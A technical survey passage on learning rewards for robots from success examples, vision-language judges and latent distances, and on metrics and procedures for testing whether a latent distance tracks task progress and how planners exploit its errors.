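Thousands of success images are too many to ask of a user, and VICE also needs millions of steps of practice. Singh and colleagues adapted VICE for a real robot in a method called VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for "reinforcement learning with active queries"). It draws negative examples from all stored experience instead of only the latest attempts. Success photographs don't include actions, so the method samples them from the current policy.

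At fixed intervals, the robot also shows a person one frame and asks whether the task is done. If the person says yes, the frame becomes a success example. Otherwise the training data needs no change, because every frame the robot sees already counts as a negative example.

Each query is about the frame with the highest success score since the last query. This worked better than the common alternative of asking about the frame the classifier is least certain of. The policy is trained to maximize the score, so the errors it can exploit are false positives, which are found among the highest-scoring frames.

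The robot, a Sawyer arm, learned three tasks from camera images of 84 by 84 pixels, without joint readings. Each task began with 80 success images. The success rates come from ten trials per entry:

| Task | Queries | Practice | Plain classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
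| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled fewer than one frame in 200. Ten trials are too few to firmly distinguish 60% from 100%, but enough to distinguish the plain classifier from VICE-RAQ. The queries may help VICE because, with only 80 photographs, many of the robot's own successes look different from all the positives and would otherwise count only as failures.

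The book task also tests whether a classifier can accept more than one outcome. The shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one. A single goal image would have required it to use the pictured slot wherever it started. In the cloth task, a reward based only on the gripper's distance from its final position failed because the gripper moved straight there without draping the cloth.

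### Predicting future success

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, train a classifier to predict whether the agent will succeed later, instead of judging the current view. They call the method recursive classification of examples (RCE). With perfect training, the classifier C(s, a) satisfies

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) p(success|s) + γ E[w]

where w is the same ratio, C/(1 − C), at the next step. The ratio is the discounted probability of future success. The algorithm works as follows:

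1. Run the policy and store its steps.
2. Draw success examples, pair each with an action from the policy, and train C towards 1 on them with weight 1 − γ.
3. Draw stored steps, compute w from the classifier's own output for the next view, and train C towards γw/(1 + γw) with weight 1 + γw.
4. Update the policy to choose actions with a high C, and repeat.

If the agent will succeed in k steps and then stay successful, the ratio C/(1 − C) is γ^k. With γ = 0.99, C is 0.50 at success, 0.47 ten steps earlier and 0.27 a hundred steps earlier, so the score still rises as the agent approaches the goal from far away. The logarithm of the ratio is proportional to the number of steps left, which makes RCE's score similar to LEXA's step counts, except that RCE uses a set of examples instead of one goal image.

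Success examples alone don't determine how likely a state is to solve the task. By Bayes' rule,

p(success|s) = p_U(s|success) · p_U(success) / p_U(s)

where p_U describes the person who supplied the examples. The examples don't reveal p_U(s), how often that person visited each state. RCE assumes it matches the robot's stored experience. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who usually tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. If the high shelf accounts for 90% of the examples and 10% of the robot's experience, and the low shelf for the reverse, the formula rates the high shelf 81 times as likely to count as success, although both are fine. They also derive a version that assumes the worst case for p_U(s), which favours policies that reach many of the examples and not just the easiest ones.

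With 200 success examples per task, RCE outperformed VICE and other methods on all seven simulated manipulation tasks that supplied the true state. Only RCE made any progress on picking an object from a bin and hammering a nail. With camera images, it learned to reach for objects whose sizes did not appear in the examples, but every method failed on harder image tasks. The classifier's outputs were poorly calibrated, so a high C can guide the policy but is not a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

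### Fitting a distribution to the successes

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, do without failures. They fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to 30 to 50 success examples and use its log-density as the reward, leaving out the constant:

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

A feature that varies widely among the examples gets a small weight. In the puck example, views A, B and C get rewards of −1.6, −4.5 and −50, which rank them in the same order as the classifier's rewards. The reward also keeps falling as the puck moves away.

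The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance that did badly in RIG. However, the formula's weights come from the spread of the successes and stay fixed during an attempt, whereas the weights in RIG came from the encoder's noise and changed from view to view.

The covariance can also express relations between objects. Suppose the plate's position along a table varies across the examples with a standard deviation of 20 cm, while the fork is on average 10 cm to its right, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Moving both by 20 cm adds a penalty of 0.5, but moving only the fork by 5 cm adds 12.5. The covariance therefore comes close to expressing the place-setting goal that a single image can't convey.

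For camera images, the method fits the Gaussian in a VAE's latent space. Each coordinate's mean is the average of the encoder's means for the examples. Its variance is the average encoder variance plus the variance of those means. This version treats coordinates separately, so it can capture a relation only if a single coordinate already encodes it.

The policy receives μ and Σ as inputs, so one policy can learn many tasks. In three simulated tests, the method consistently beat VICE and ended up about as close to the goal as an agent with the true reward. In one test, which used images, a robot had to move its hand to a fixed place despite visual distractors. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that VICE often failed because it was designed for hundreds or thousands of examples.

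### Learning to infer a goal from five pictures

Xie and colleagues also start from a few successes, but they first train the classifier on many other tasks. For each training task, the algorithm adapts the classifier to a few success images with gradient descent. It then tests the adapted classifier on other images of the same task, including successes and failures, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next adaptation works better. For a new task, the user supplies five success images and no failures.

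The training set for arranging objects with a real arm covered 122 tasks, with about 25 successes and 45 failures each. The arm was in a random position in every image, and about a third of the images contained random distractors. The network could therefore learn from the earlier tasks that the arm's pose doesn't matter, even if five new images happened to suggest that it does.

The comparison methods used the same five pictures and took the distance to the closest one:

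| Test in simulation | Pixel distance | Autoencoder latent distance | Few-shot classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object, success rate | 33.0% | 44.0% | 77.8% |
| Shaping a rope, median error | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Several goal images are therefore not enough if the distance still counts every difference from the nearest one. On the real arm, the classifier also did substantially better than both distances across 20 tasks with new objects. New distractors were the most common cause of failure.

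Training the classifier on other tasks doesn't stop a policy from exploiting it. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the policy maximised the classifier's score without shaping the rope correctly.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can replace the user's pictures with an instruction such as "open the drawer". *RoboJev* (2026), which introduces one such success detector, summarises how several of these models learn:

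| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| Success VQA | Questions about whether the robot succeeded |
| Video-Language Critic | A contrastive loss and a loss for ranking frames in time |
| RoboReward | Varied robot data, counterfactual instructions and shorter clips |
| Robometer | Progress values for frames and preferences between attempts |

Counterfactual instructions provide negative examples without the need to film failed attempts. A video of a robot successfully following the instruction "open the drawer" can also serve as an example of failure for "close the drawer".

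*RoboJev* adds a small number of weights to adapt the language part of an existing model and leaves the vision encoder frozen. It trains on two large datasets, Open X-Embodiment and DROID, which cover many tasks and robots but differ in camera viewpoint and success labeling.

*D&A* (2026) reports that existing methods often credit failed attempts with progress. One cause is training on the order of frames. Later frames in a successful demonstration are usually closer to the goal, so a model can learn to treat the passage of time as progress. VIP carries the same risk because it assumes that every clip ends in success. A leading model that is simply prompted tends instead to act as a yes-or-no detector and miss partial progress.

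*D&A* splits the judgement into two prompts. The model first describes what happens in the video and writes what complete success would look like. It then scores the description against explicit criteria. The method needs no robot training data, and it matched or outperformed specially trained reward models across tasks, robots and benchmarks. Policies could also learn efficiently from its scores. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) provides a benchmark for attempts that go wrong and then recover, where true progress falls before it rises again.

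### Ranking candidate goal images

*GoalLadder* uses a vision-language model to choose the goal image and a latent distance to reach it:

1. The agent makes an attempt, and the algorithm samples five views from it.
2. The model compares each view with the current best goal image and decides which is closer to fulfilling the instruction. Views that win join a buffer of at most ten candidates.
3. The model compares pairs of candidates, and each result updates their ratings.
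4. Every 5,000 steps, the candidate with the highest rating becomes the new goal image. As in RIG, the reward is the negative distance to it in a VAE's latent space.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. A candidate with rating e_i has an expected score against one with rating e_j of

E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_j − e_i)/C))

and its rating changes by T(S_i − E_i), where S_i is the actual result. With the usual chess values (C = 400, T = 32, and S = 1 for a win and 0 for a loss), a candidate rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1,000. If the model wrongly picks the weaker one, the ratings become 1,176 and 1,024, so a single mistake doesn't change the order.

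*GoalLadder* averaged about 95% success across two classic control tasks and five simulated manipulation tasks. The next best method, RL-VLM-F, reached about 45% with the same vision-language model and number of queries. RL-VLM-F trains a reward function on the model's comparisons, so wrong comparisons affect the reward directly. Rewards based on CLIP similarity failed almost entirely. On the manipulation tasks, *GoalLadder* needed about 4,500 queries on average. An earlier method, PEBBLE, needed about 15,000 comparisons to do as well, even though its comparisons were always correct.

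The design also eases two problems with goal images. Each goal is a view the agent has already reached, so it is always physically possible and often not far away. It also shows the arm in a pose the robot actually had at that stage of the task, so matching that pose is less likely to lead the robot away from the goal than matching the pose in a staged photograph.

The reward still depends on visual similarity, and the goal must be recognisable in a single image. The VAE used β = 0.1, which makes it less likely to drop small objects than RIG's β = 5. All tests ran in simulation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, made the comparisons, and current models may make fewer of the mistakes that the ratings have to compensate for.

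### What the examples must contain

A classifier's reward can be flat far from success. In the first example, the probability is about 10⁻²¹ when the puck is 1 away and even smaller at 2, so both are effectively zero. Their logarithms, −47 and −196, differ clearly, but a network trained only to separate two sets of images may not reproduce this difference. *TarGF* (2022), a method for rearranging objects from examples, points out that the difficulty remains even if the distribution of successes is known exactly, because successful states fill so little of the state space.

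Singh and colleagues smooth the classifier with mixup, which trains it on blends of two images and their labels. A blend of 30% success image and 70% failure image gets the label 0.3. In simulation, mixup helped a lot with opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly hurt pushing. Xie and colleagues set the reward to zero whenever the predicted probability is below a threshold, which reduces false positives but makes the reward flatter.

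Examples can also share an accident. Suppose someone took all the success photographs with the arm in nearly the same pose, so that the arm coordinate a also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The odds become

100 · exp(−49.5(p² + a²))

The classifier's score for view A, with the puck on the mark, falls from 0.91 to almost 0, while its score for view B, with the puck off the mark, rises from 0.10 to 0.54. The classifier now favours views that match the arm's pose, as a single-image distance does. More photographs with the same arm pose wouldn't help. A fitted Gaussian has the same weakness, because it gives a large weight to features that vary little.

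In VICE, the discriminator can learn an accidental difference between positives and negatives instead of the task. If all the photographs were taken in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the discriminator can tell them apart by the light alone and reject every view the robot produces, wherever the puck is.

Near misses are the most useful failures for training a success classifier. If every failure in the training set has the puck at least 0.5 from the target, a classifier can fit the data perfectly and still label a puck 0.3 away as a success. Near misses are tedious to stage by hand, but when the agent's own observations are used as failures, the agent produces more near misses as it improves.

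## Measuring whether latent distance tracks progress

Latent distances, step counts and classifier scores are all used as proxies for task progress, and the same five tests apply to each. The table lists the tests roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence that an agent using the score will perform well.

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the cost over known states | A way to put the scene into chosen states | Prediction errors and unmapped states |
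| Correlation with true distance | True states for a few hundred images | Errors among the states a search compares |
| Order of frames in successful videos | Videos | Views that no successful attempt contains |
| Ranking of plans by real outcome | A simulator that can restart from the same state | Whether the search finds good plans at all |
| Final success | Complete attempts | Why the agent succeeded or failed |

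### Maps and correlations

A map of latent distance is the easiest test to interpret, and in TwoRoom it showed false basins that would not have been visible in a single number. But maps are practical only when the state has few dimensions. With 20 values per dimension, a dot in a room has 400 states, while Push-T has 3.2 million because the pusher has two coordinates and the block has three.

Correlating latent distance with true distance requires only a sample of states, but a single correlation over all distances can hide a failure at one range. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports a correlation of 0.43 over all pairs of positions in TwoRoom. The correlation was 0.67 for pairs less than 20 units apart, 0.18 for pairs 20 to 40 units apart, and 0.12 or less in every band from 40 to 120 units. Part of this drop comes from the narrow bands, since the same scatter lowers a correlation more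 when the true distances hardly differ. The average latent distance in each band stops rising at about 80 units, which is better evidence that latent distance stops tracking true distance at long range.

Computing one correlation over several goals can hide a latent distance's failure to track progress toward each goal. Suppose two states are 1 and 2 cm from one goal and have latent distances of 2 and 1. Two other states are 11 and 12 cm from a second goal and have latent distances of 12 and 11. The Spearman correlation over all four is 0.6, although the order is wrong for both goals. An agent pursues one goal at a time, so it is more useful to compute the correlation separately for each goal and then average the results.

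### The order of frames

Value-order correlation can be computed without the true states. It is the Spearman correlation between the frames' positions in a video of a successful attempt and their scores. For a latent distance, a frame's score is the negative of its distance to the goal image. The correlation is +1 if the score rises from every frame to the next.

The weakness of this test is that it treats elapsed time as progress. In this example, the arm spends half of the video reaching for the puck:

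| Frame | Puck to goal | Latent distance that reflects only the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cm | 5 |
| 2 | 20 cm | 4 |
| 3 | 20 cm | 3 |
| 4 | 15 cm | 2 |
| 5 | 7 cm | 1 |
| 6 | 0 cm | 0 |

The puck's true distance has a value-order correlation of only 0.94 because that distance does not change over the first three frames. The latent distance that ignores the puck has a correlation of 1, and so would one that tracked a shadow moving steadily across the table.

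Elapsed time also does not match progress when a person pauses, drops the object or takes a detour. The time between two frames can greatly overstate the distance between the states they show. For example, an agent that moves 1 cm in a random direction at every step is typically only about 10 cm from its starting point after 100 steps. In a failed attempt, time passes without lasting progress.

A high value-order correlation is therefore only weak evidence that a latent distance will be useful for planning. The correlation covers only views along successful routes, while a planner has to compare good actions with bad ones. A low correlation is more informative, but a slow or hesitant demonstration can also produce one.

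### Ranking plans by their real outcomes

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, test the distance on the decision a planner has to make. They separate two properties of a latent space:

- **Information sufficiency:** simple probes can read the quantities that matter for the task from the latent.
- **Decision-metric alignment:** of any two plans, the one with the lower latent cost also has the lower real cost.

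A latent space can encode an object's position even if its distances don't track progress toward the goal. Suppose a puck is x cm and y cm from its goal along two axes, and the encoder outputs (x, 0.1y). A probe can recover both numbers exactly. But a plan that leaves the puck 10 cm off along y has a latent distance of 1, and a plan that leaves it 3 cm off along x has a latent distance of 3, so a planner that minimizes latent distance chooses the worse plan.

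Plan-Real Spearman measures how well the two rankings agree:

1. Take a start and a goal about 25 steps apart from a recording that the model did not train on.
2. Draw 64 random action sequences from the distribution that CEM starts with.
3. Compute the latent cost of each sequence with the world model.
4. Run each sequence in the simulator from the same start, and measure the distance between the final state and the goal state.
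5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of costs.
6. Repeat for 30 start-goal pairs and average the results.

The test works only if the plans have different outcomes. In the cube task, most random plans never touch the cube, and in some sets 63 of the 64 plans had exactly the same real cost, so Wang and colleagues do not report a correlation for this task. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) ran a similar test at two levels of difficulty. On the easy level, where real costs differed widely, the correlation was 0.84 for LeWorldModel with an added inverse model and −0.02 for the plain version. On the harder level, the plans moved the object by a median of only 2.6 pixels, and the correlation for the version with the inverse model fell to 0.12.

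### When the right order is certain

Wang and colleagues also derive a condition under which the latent cost must rank two plans correctly. Let c be a plan's real cost and ĉ its latent cost, the unsquared distance between the predicted last latent and the goal's latent. The derivation makes two assumptions:

- The encoder stretches every true distance to the goal by a factor between μ and L.
- The predicted last latent is at most ε away from the latent of the view the plan really leads to.

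By the triangle inequality,

μc − ε ≤ ĉ ≤ Lc + ε

Suppose plan i has a lower real cost than plan j. The order is certain if the highest possible latent cost of i is below the lowest possible latent cost of j, which means

μc_j > Lc_i + 2ε

With μ = 0.8, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.1, the condition gives:

| Real costs | Highest latent cost of the better plan | Lowest latent cost of the worse plan | Order certain? |
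|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1 and 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.18 | No |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.14 | No |

The latent cost may still rank the last two pairs correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. To guarantee a correct ranking when the better plan has a latent cost of 1, the worse plan's must be above 1.75. When the better plan's is 0.1, the worse plan's must be above 0.4, four times as much, because the prediction error matters more near the goal.

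The constants are unknown in practice, and the condition can be very hard to meet. In TwoRoom, the average latent distance is about 16 for positions roughly 10 units apart and about 20 for positions roughly 225 units apart, so the stretch factor falls from about 1.6 to 0.09. Even with perfect predictions, latent distance would be guaranteed to rank two plans correctly only if one ended about 18 times as far from the goal as the other.

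Wang and colleagues tested a softer version of the condition on Push-T that replaces the constants with each plan's deviation from a fitted straight line. Only 29% to 33% of plan pairs met it in the models that had not collapsed. The share of pairs that met it was closely related to the rank correlation (0.90 over 100 cases), but both are computed from the same costs, so this is not independent support for the theory.

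### Similar information, different success

The main experiment compares versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T after one pass through the training data. One version adds an inverse model. DA-LeWM also adds a network that predicts the next actions from the current latent and the goal's latent. A third version, "all heads", also predicts reward and value, but an error in its targets makes its results hard to interpret. The planner uses only the latent distance, not the extra networks.

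The probe columns show the share of variance that a linear probe explains. A negative number means the probe does worse than always guessing the average.

| Version | Probe: state | Probe: action | Probe: action towards goal | Plan-Real Spearman | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With inverse model | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| All heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
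| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |
| Without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 | 2.0% |

Among the first four versions, probe scores differ by at most 0.03, while success rates range from 49% to 93%. The probes detect the collapse in the last row but are not useful for predicting which of the other versions will plan well.

Plan-Real Spearman does better because it separates plain LeWorldModel from the three improved versions, but it doesn't separate those three from each other. The version with only an inverse model has a correlation of 0.42 and succeeds 64% of the time, while DA-LeWM has a correlation of 0.41 and succeeds 93% of the time. A good rank correlation on random plans therefore isn't enough to predict how often the agent will succeed.

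Chance may explain part of this gap, since each version was trained only once. The gap between DA-LeWM and the plain model was also measured early in training. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with the published figure of 96% for LeWorldModel.

The real cost may be another reason. On Push-T, a plan can rank well by this cost and still fail. The cost is the plain Euclidean distance over seven numbers: the positions of the pusher and the block, the block's angle, and the pusher's velocity. Success doesn't depend on velocity. It does require the angle to be within 20 degrees, but an error of that size is only 0.35 radians, so it adds little to the cost compared with a position error of 20 units.

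Hara and Suzuki saw a similar mismatch in their cube-stacking task. They ranked each recorded action sequence against 63 noisy copies of it. Training the latent on the hand's position raised the share of trials with the recording in the top five from 50% to 85%, but didn't improve success. Training on both the hand and the objects did improve success, though the share was almost the same, at 83%.

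### Ranking as the search narrows

CEM compares random plans only in its first round. CEM-stage Spearman repeats the test at three points of the search: in the first round, halfway through, and among the 30 elites of the last round. Wang and colleagues measured it on 15 start-goal pairs:

| Version | First round | Halfway | Last elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| With inverse model | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
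| All heads | 0.52 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

By the end of the search, the latent cost barely distinguishes better plans from worse ones among those that remain, whichever version computes it. The bound predicts this difficulty in ranking because similar plans have similar real costs.

The near-zero values don't mean that all four searches end equally well. Thirty similar plans that all reach the goal and thirty similar plans that all miss it can have the same rank correlation. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, add two measures that tell these cases apart. Coverage is the share of episodes in which at least one of the final plans succeeds. Normalised regret compares the plan with the best score to the best plan available:

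NR = Σ (J_top − J_best) / Σ (J_mean − J_best)

J is the true cost, and the sums run over episodes. If three plans have true costs of 0.5, 1 and 3 and the second has the best score, NR is 0.5/1 = 0.5. Always picking the best plan gives 0, and picking at random gives 1 on average. Zhang and Li define J as the error divided by the tolerance of the success test, so a plan succeeds exactly when J is below 1.

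They applied these measures to two released planners, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. With JEPA-WM and a small search in PointMaze, coverage was 90%, but the plan with the best score succeeded in only 56% of episodes. On Push-T, coverage was 26%, so most episodes would have failed even if the score had ranked the plans perfectly.

### Encoder or predictor

A poor ranking can come from the distance or from the world model's predictions. Lin and Zhao (2026), in *CARE-WM*, separate the two by also encoding the view that each plan really leads to. This gives every plan three costs: the predicted latent cost, the latent cost of the real outcome, and the true cost. Their own method, CARE-WM, trains LeWorldModel's predictor on its own predictions and adjusts the weight of SIGReg during training. The average rank correlations over 2,048 start-goal pairs were:

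| Costs compared | Push-T: LeWorldModel | Push-T: CARE-WM | TwoRoom: LeWorldModel | TwoRoom: CARE-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome's latent cost and true cost | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Predicted and real outcome's latent cost | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Predicted latent cost and true cost | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The first row tests the encoder and the distance, and the second tests the predictor. Most of the improvement on Push-T is in the second row, while both rows improve on TwoRoom.

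Lin and Zhao's rank correlation of 0.85 for LeWorldModel on Push-T can't be compared with the 0.28 that Wang and colleagues found, because Lin and Zhao used noisy copies of a demonstration as plans, trained their models for 50 passes over the data instead of one, and based the true cost on the success test.

Even with a correlation above 0.9, the plans with the lowest predicted cost can be ranked incorrectly. Lin and Zhao looked at the four lowest-cost plans in cases where some of them succeeded and others failed. When they paired each failed plan with each successful one, CARE-WM gave the failed plan a lower cost in 38% of pairs on Push-T and 51% on TwoRoom. These figures are rough because only 106 Push-T cases and 39 TwoRoom cases qualified.

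The second row alone does not measure task progress. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) reports this comparison, along with regret and the overlap between the best 10% of plans under each cost. It notes that these measures test only whether a model's predictions agree with its own encoder. This means an encoder that ignored the puck could do well on all of them.

Zhang and Li use the same separation and add a control with the wrong goal image. For JEPA-WM's last round of candidates, the normalised regret was:

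| Task | Predicted outcome | Real outcome | Real outcome, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

In PointMaze, nearly all of the regret comes from prediction errors, but on Push-T most of it remains even when the planner sees the real outcome. With the wrong goal, the score generally does no better than chance, as it should. One exception is a set of simple hand-built action sequences on Push-T, where regret was 0.36 with the right goal and 0.38 with the wrong one. The score ranked those plans well for reasons almost unrelated to the goal, and a test without the wrong-goal control would have counted that as success.

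### What final success hides

Success in complete episodes is the result that matters, but it depends on the search and replanning as well as the distance. When JEPA-WM replanned after every action, it succeeded in about 90% of PointMaze episodes with both a small and a large search. But with the small search, choosing by score missed more than a third of the successes available among a single plan's final candidates. With the large search, the top-scoring candidate succeeded no more often than a random one from the last round (76% against 77%).

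Success rates also depend on how many trials are easy. In Hara and Suzuki's tests on the cube task, 745 of 2,000 trials met the success criterion before the robot moved. The baseline's success rate was 68.5% over all trials but 49.7% over the other trials, which did not start out meeting the criterion. On Push-T, the criterion combines the position errors of the pusher and the block, and the pusher typically accounted for 86% of the squared error. A model can therefore improve its score by placing the pusher more precisely, even if it places the block no better.

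Small samples are also a problem, because a success rate near 50% measured over 50 episodes has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. Hara and Suzuki gave both models the same 2,000 trials and compared only the trials where the outcomes differed, which lets them detect differences of a few points.

A score that ranks plans better can still result in fewer successes. Zhang and Li trained a network on the number of frames between two views and used it to score PointMaze plans. On a fixed set of plans, it cut the average regret from 2.64 to 1.33. But when it chose among the planner's final candidates, successes fell from 33 to 28 out of 48, and when it guided the whole search, they fell to 21. Regret was computed from the ball's position and velocity, while success depended only on position. In most of the episodes that the network lost, its plan ended closer to the goal when velocity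 was included. A search can also find plans that exploit errors in the score, and a fixed set may not contain such plans.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

For a policy learner, the size of the reward matters as well as its order. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions directly. EPIC ignores two changes that never affect which policy is best: multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and adding a shaping term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state.

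EPIC first removes the shaping from each reward R:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average runs over independently drawn states S and S′ and actions A. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two results over a sample of steps, and the distance between the rewards is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

D is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

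If the reward is minus the latent distance from the next view to the goal image, the terms in the average add up to a constant. EPIC then reduces to the ordinary correlation between latent distance and true distance for that goal. A correlation of 0.43 gives D = 0.54, and 0.99 gives D = 0.07.

EPIC therefore suits image goals but adds little to a correlation when both rewards are plain distances. It is more useful for rewards in other forms, such as VIP's, which is the drop in distance from one view to the next. This reward looks very different from the distance itself, but for γ below 1, removing the shaping leaves −(1 − γ) times the distance, plus a constant. EPIC therefore treats it as equivalent to negative distance. If the reward is exactly d(s) − γd(s′), removing the shaping leaves no variation to correlate.

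Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small D limits the regret, the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16K ||R|| D / (1 − γ)

||R|| is the typical size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and grows if the sample underrepresents steps that the best policies take. With K = 1 and D = 0.07, the limit is 1.1 ||R||/(1 − γ), which is more than the whole return from a reward of typical size at every step. Even a correlation of 0.99 thus guarantees very little.

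EPIC can be too strict for a planner. Squaring the true distance doesn't change CEM's choices, but it gives an EPIC distance of D = 0.13 if the true distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Later methods mostly address which steps to average over. *STARC* (2023) describes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which also requires the probabilities of moving between states. The paper generalises such measures into a family. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that EPIC does poorly when the sample contains only a small share of the possible steps, because the averages become unreliable. This unreliability matters less for a plain latent distance, where the averages only add a constant, but the sample still has to cover the views the agent will reach.

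### A procedure

The following steps test a latent distance in a simulator:

1. **Define the true cost from the success test.** Divide each error by its tolerance and take the largest result, so that a cost below 1 means success. Leave out anything the test ignores, such as velocity.
2. **Choose start-goal pairs.** Use at least 30 at each distance the agent will face, from recordings the model did not train on. Remove pairs that already count as successes at the start.
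3. **Plot latent distance against true cost for each goal.** Look for a plateau far from the goal. Then move only the object, and then only the robot, to see how much each one changes the distance.
4. **Collect 64 plans per pair from each of three sources:** random actions, noisy copies of a demonstration, and the last round of the planner's own search. Count the distinct true costs, and report pairs that have too few to rank.
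5. **Run every plan and record its three costs.** Compute the rank correlations within each pair and average them. Add normalised regret and coverage for the last round.
6. **Repeat the ranking with the wrong goal image.** If it hardly gets worse, choose plans whose order depends more on the goal.
7. **Run complete attempts with and without replanning.** Give every distance the same trials, several hundred if possible, and compare the outcomes trial by trial.

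If the latent cost computed from real outcomes ranks plans badly, the encoder or the distance needs to be improved. If only the cost computed from predicted outcomes ranks them badly, the problem is in the world model. If both costs rank plans well but coverage is low, a wider search may help more than a new distance.

A real robot can't restart 64 times from exactly the same state, but stored attempts can partly replace step 5. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) takes pairs of action sequences with known outcomes and counts how often the latent cost ranks them correctly, with a tie counting as half. It leaves out attempts that either of the compared models produced. For step 7, a person can measure how far the puck ended from its goal.

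## How search exploits errors in the distance

A planner acts on the few plans with the lowest estimated distance to the goal, and a plan is more likely to be among them if an error has lowered its estimate. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* notes that a rank correlation describes a whole set of candidates, while CEM uses only those with the lowest estimates. A distance can therefore be accurate on average and still lead the planner to a bad plan.

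### Picking the most favourable error

Suppose all candidates have the same true cost and each score adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the candidate with the most negative error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give the chosen candidate an expected error of −1.54σ when there are 10 candidates and −2.88σ when there are 300. With a true cost of 5 and σ = 1, the candidate chosen from 300 has a score of about 2.1 on average.

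*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, for three options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85 if the true values are equal, 0.54 if they are 1 apart and 0.07 if they are 3 apart.

CEM moves in the unfavourable direction, because each round leaves plans that are more alike. If the true costs have a standard deviation of τ and the errors are independent of them, the real share of a difference in score is on average

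τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, this share is 80% when τ = 1 and 20% when τ = 0.25. This decrease fits the CEM-stage Spearman correlation, which drops to around zero among the last elites.

Errors of this kind make the score too optimistic, but a larger search still finds slightly better plans on average. A larger search does harm when the largest errors belong to bad plans. Suppose that 99% of candidate plans get an exact score between 1 and 10, and that the other 1% should score 10 but score 0. The average error is only −0.1. The planner picks a misjudged plan whenever the batch contains one, which happens 9.6% of the time with a batch of 10 and 95% of the time with a batch of 300.

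### Three routes to a false success

A plan or policy can get a good score without doing the task in three ways:

| Route | Latent distance after the real outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | High | The actions don't lead to the predicted latent |
| Look-alike view | Low | The view resembles the goal image, but the task isn't done |
| Irrelevant feature | Lower than before | The robot matched something else in the goal image |

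In the first route, the world model may predict a latent that no real image would produce. It may also predict the latent of a real view that the actions don't reach. A policy rewarded only for real camera views can't exploit either error.

Look-alike views often involve occlusion. With a single camera, a cube held in front of its target can look almost the same as a cube resting on the target. Encoders can also confuse views that people can tell apart. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) sent LeWorldModel's planner to a different pose by changing a goal image by at most 4/255 per pixel. Random noise of twice that size did no harm.

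In the third route, the prediction and the encoding can both be correct. The robot puts the mug back or copies the arm's pose, and the distance falls because it depends on those features.

### Longer searches with worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often the first route misleads a planner. They used the released DINO-WM and LeWorldModel with CEM, which sampled 300 action sequences per round. After every round, they restarted the simulator and executed the current plan. Wall, like TwoRoom, has two rooms and a door.

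| Task | Best round | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (DINO-WM) | 56% | 39% | 28% |
| Cube (LeWorldModel) | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| TwoRoom (LeWorldModel) | 80% | 77% | 75% |

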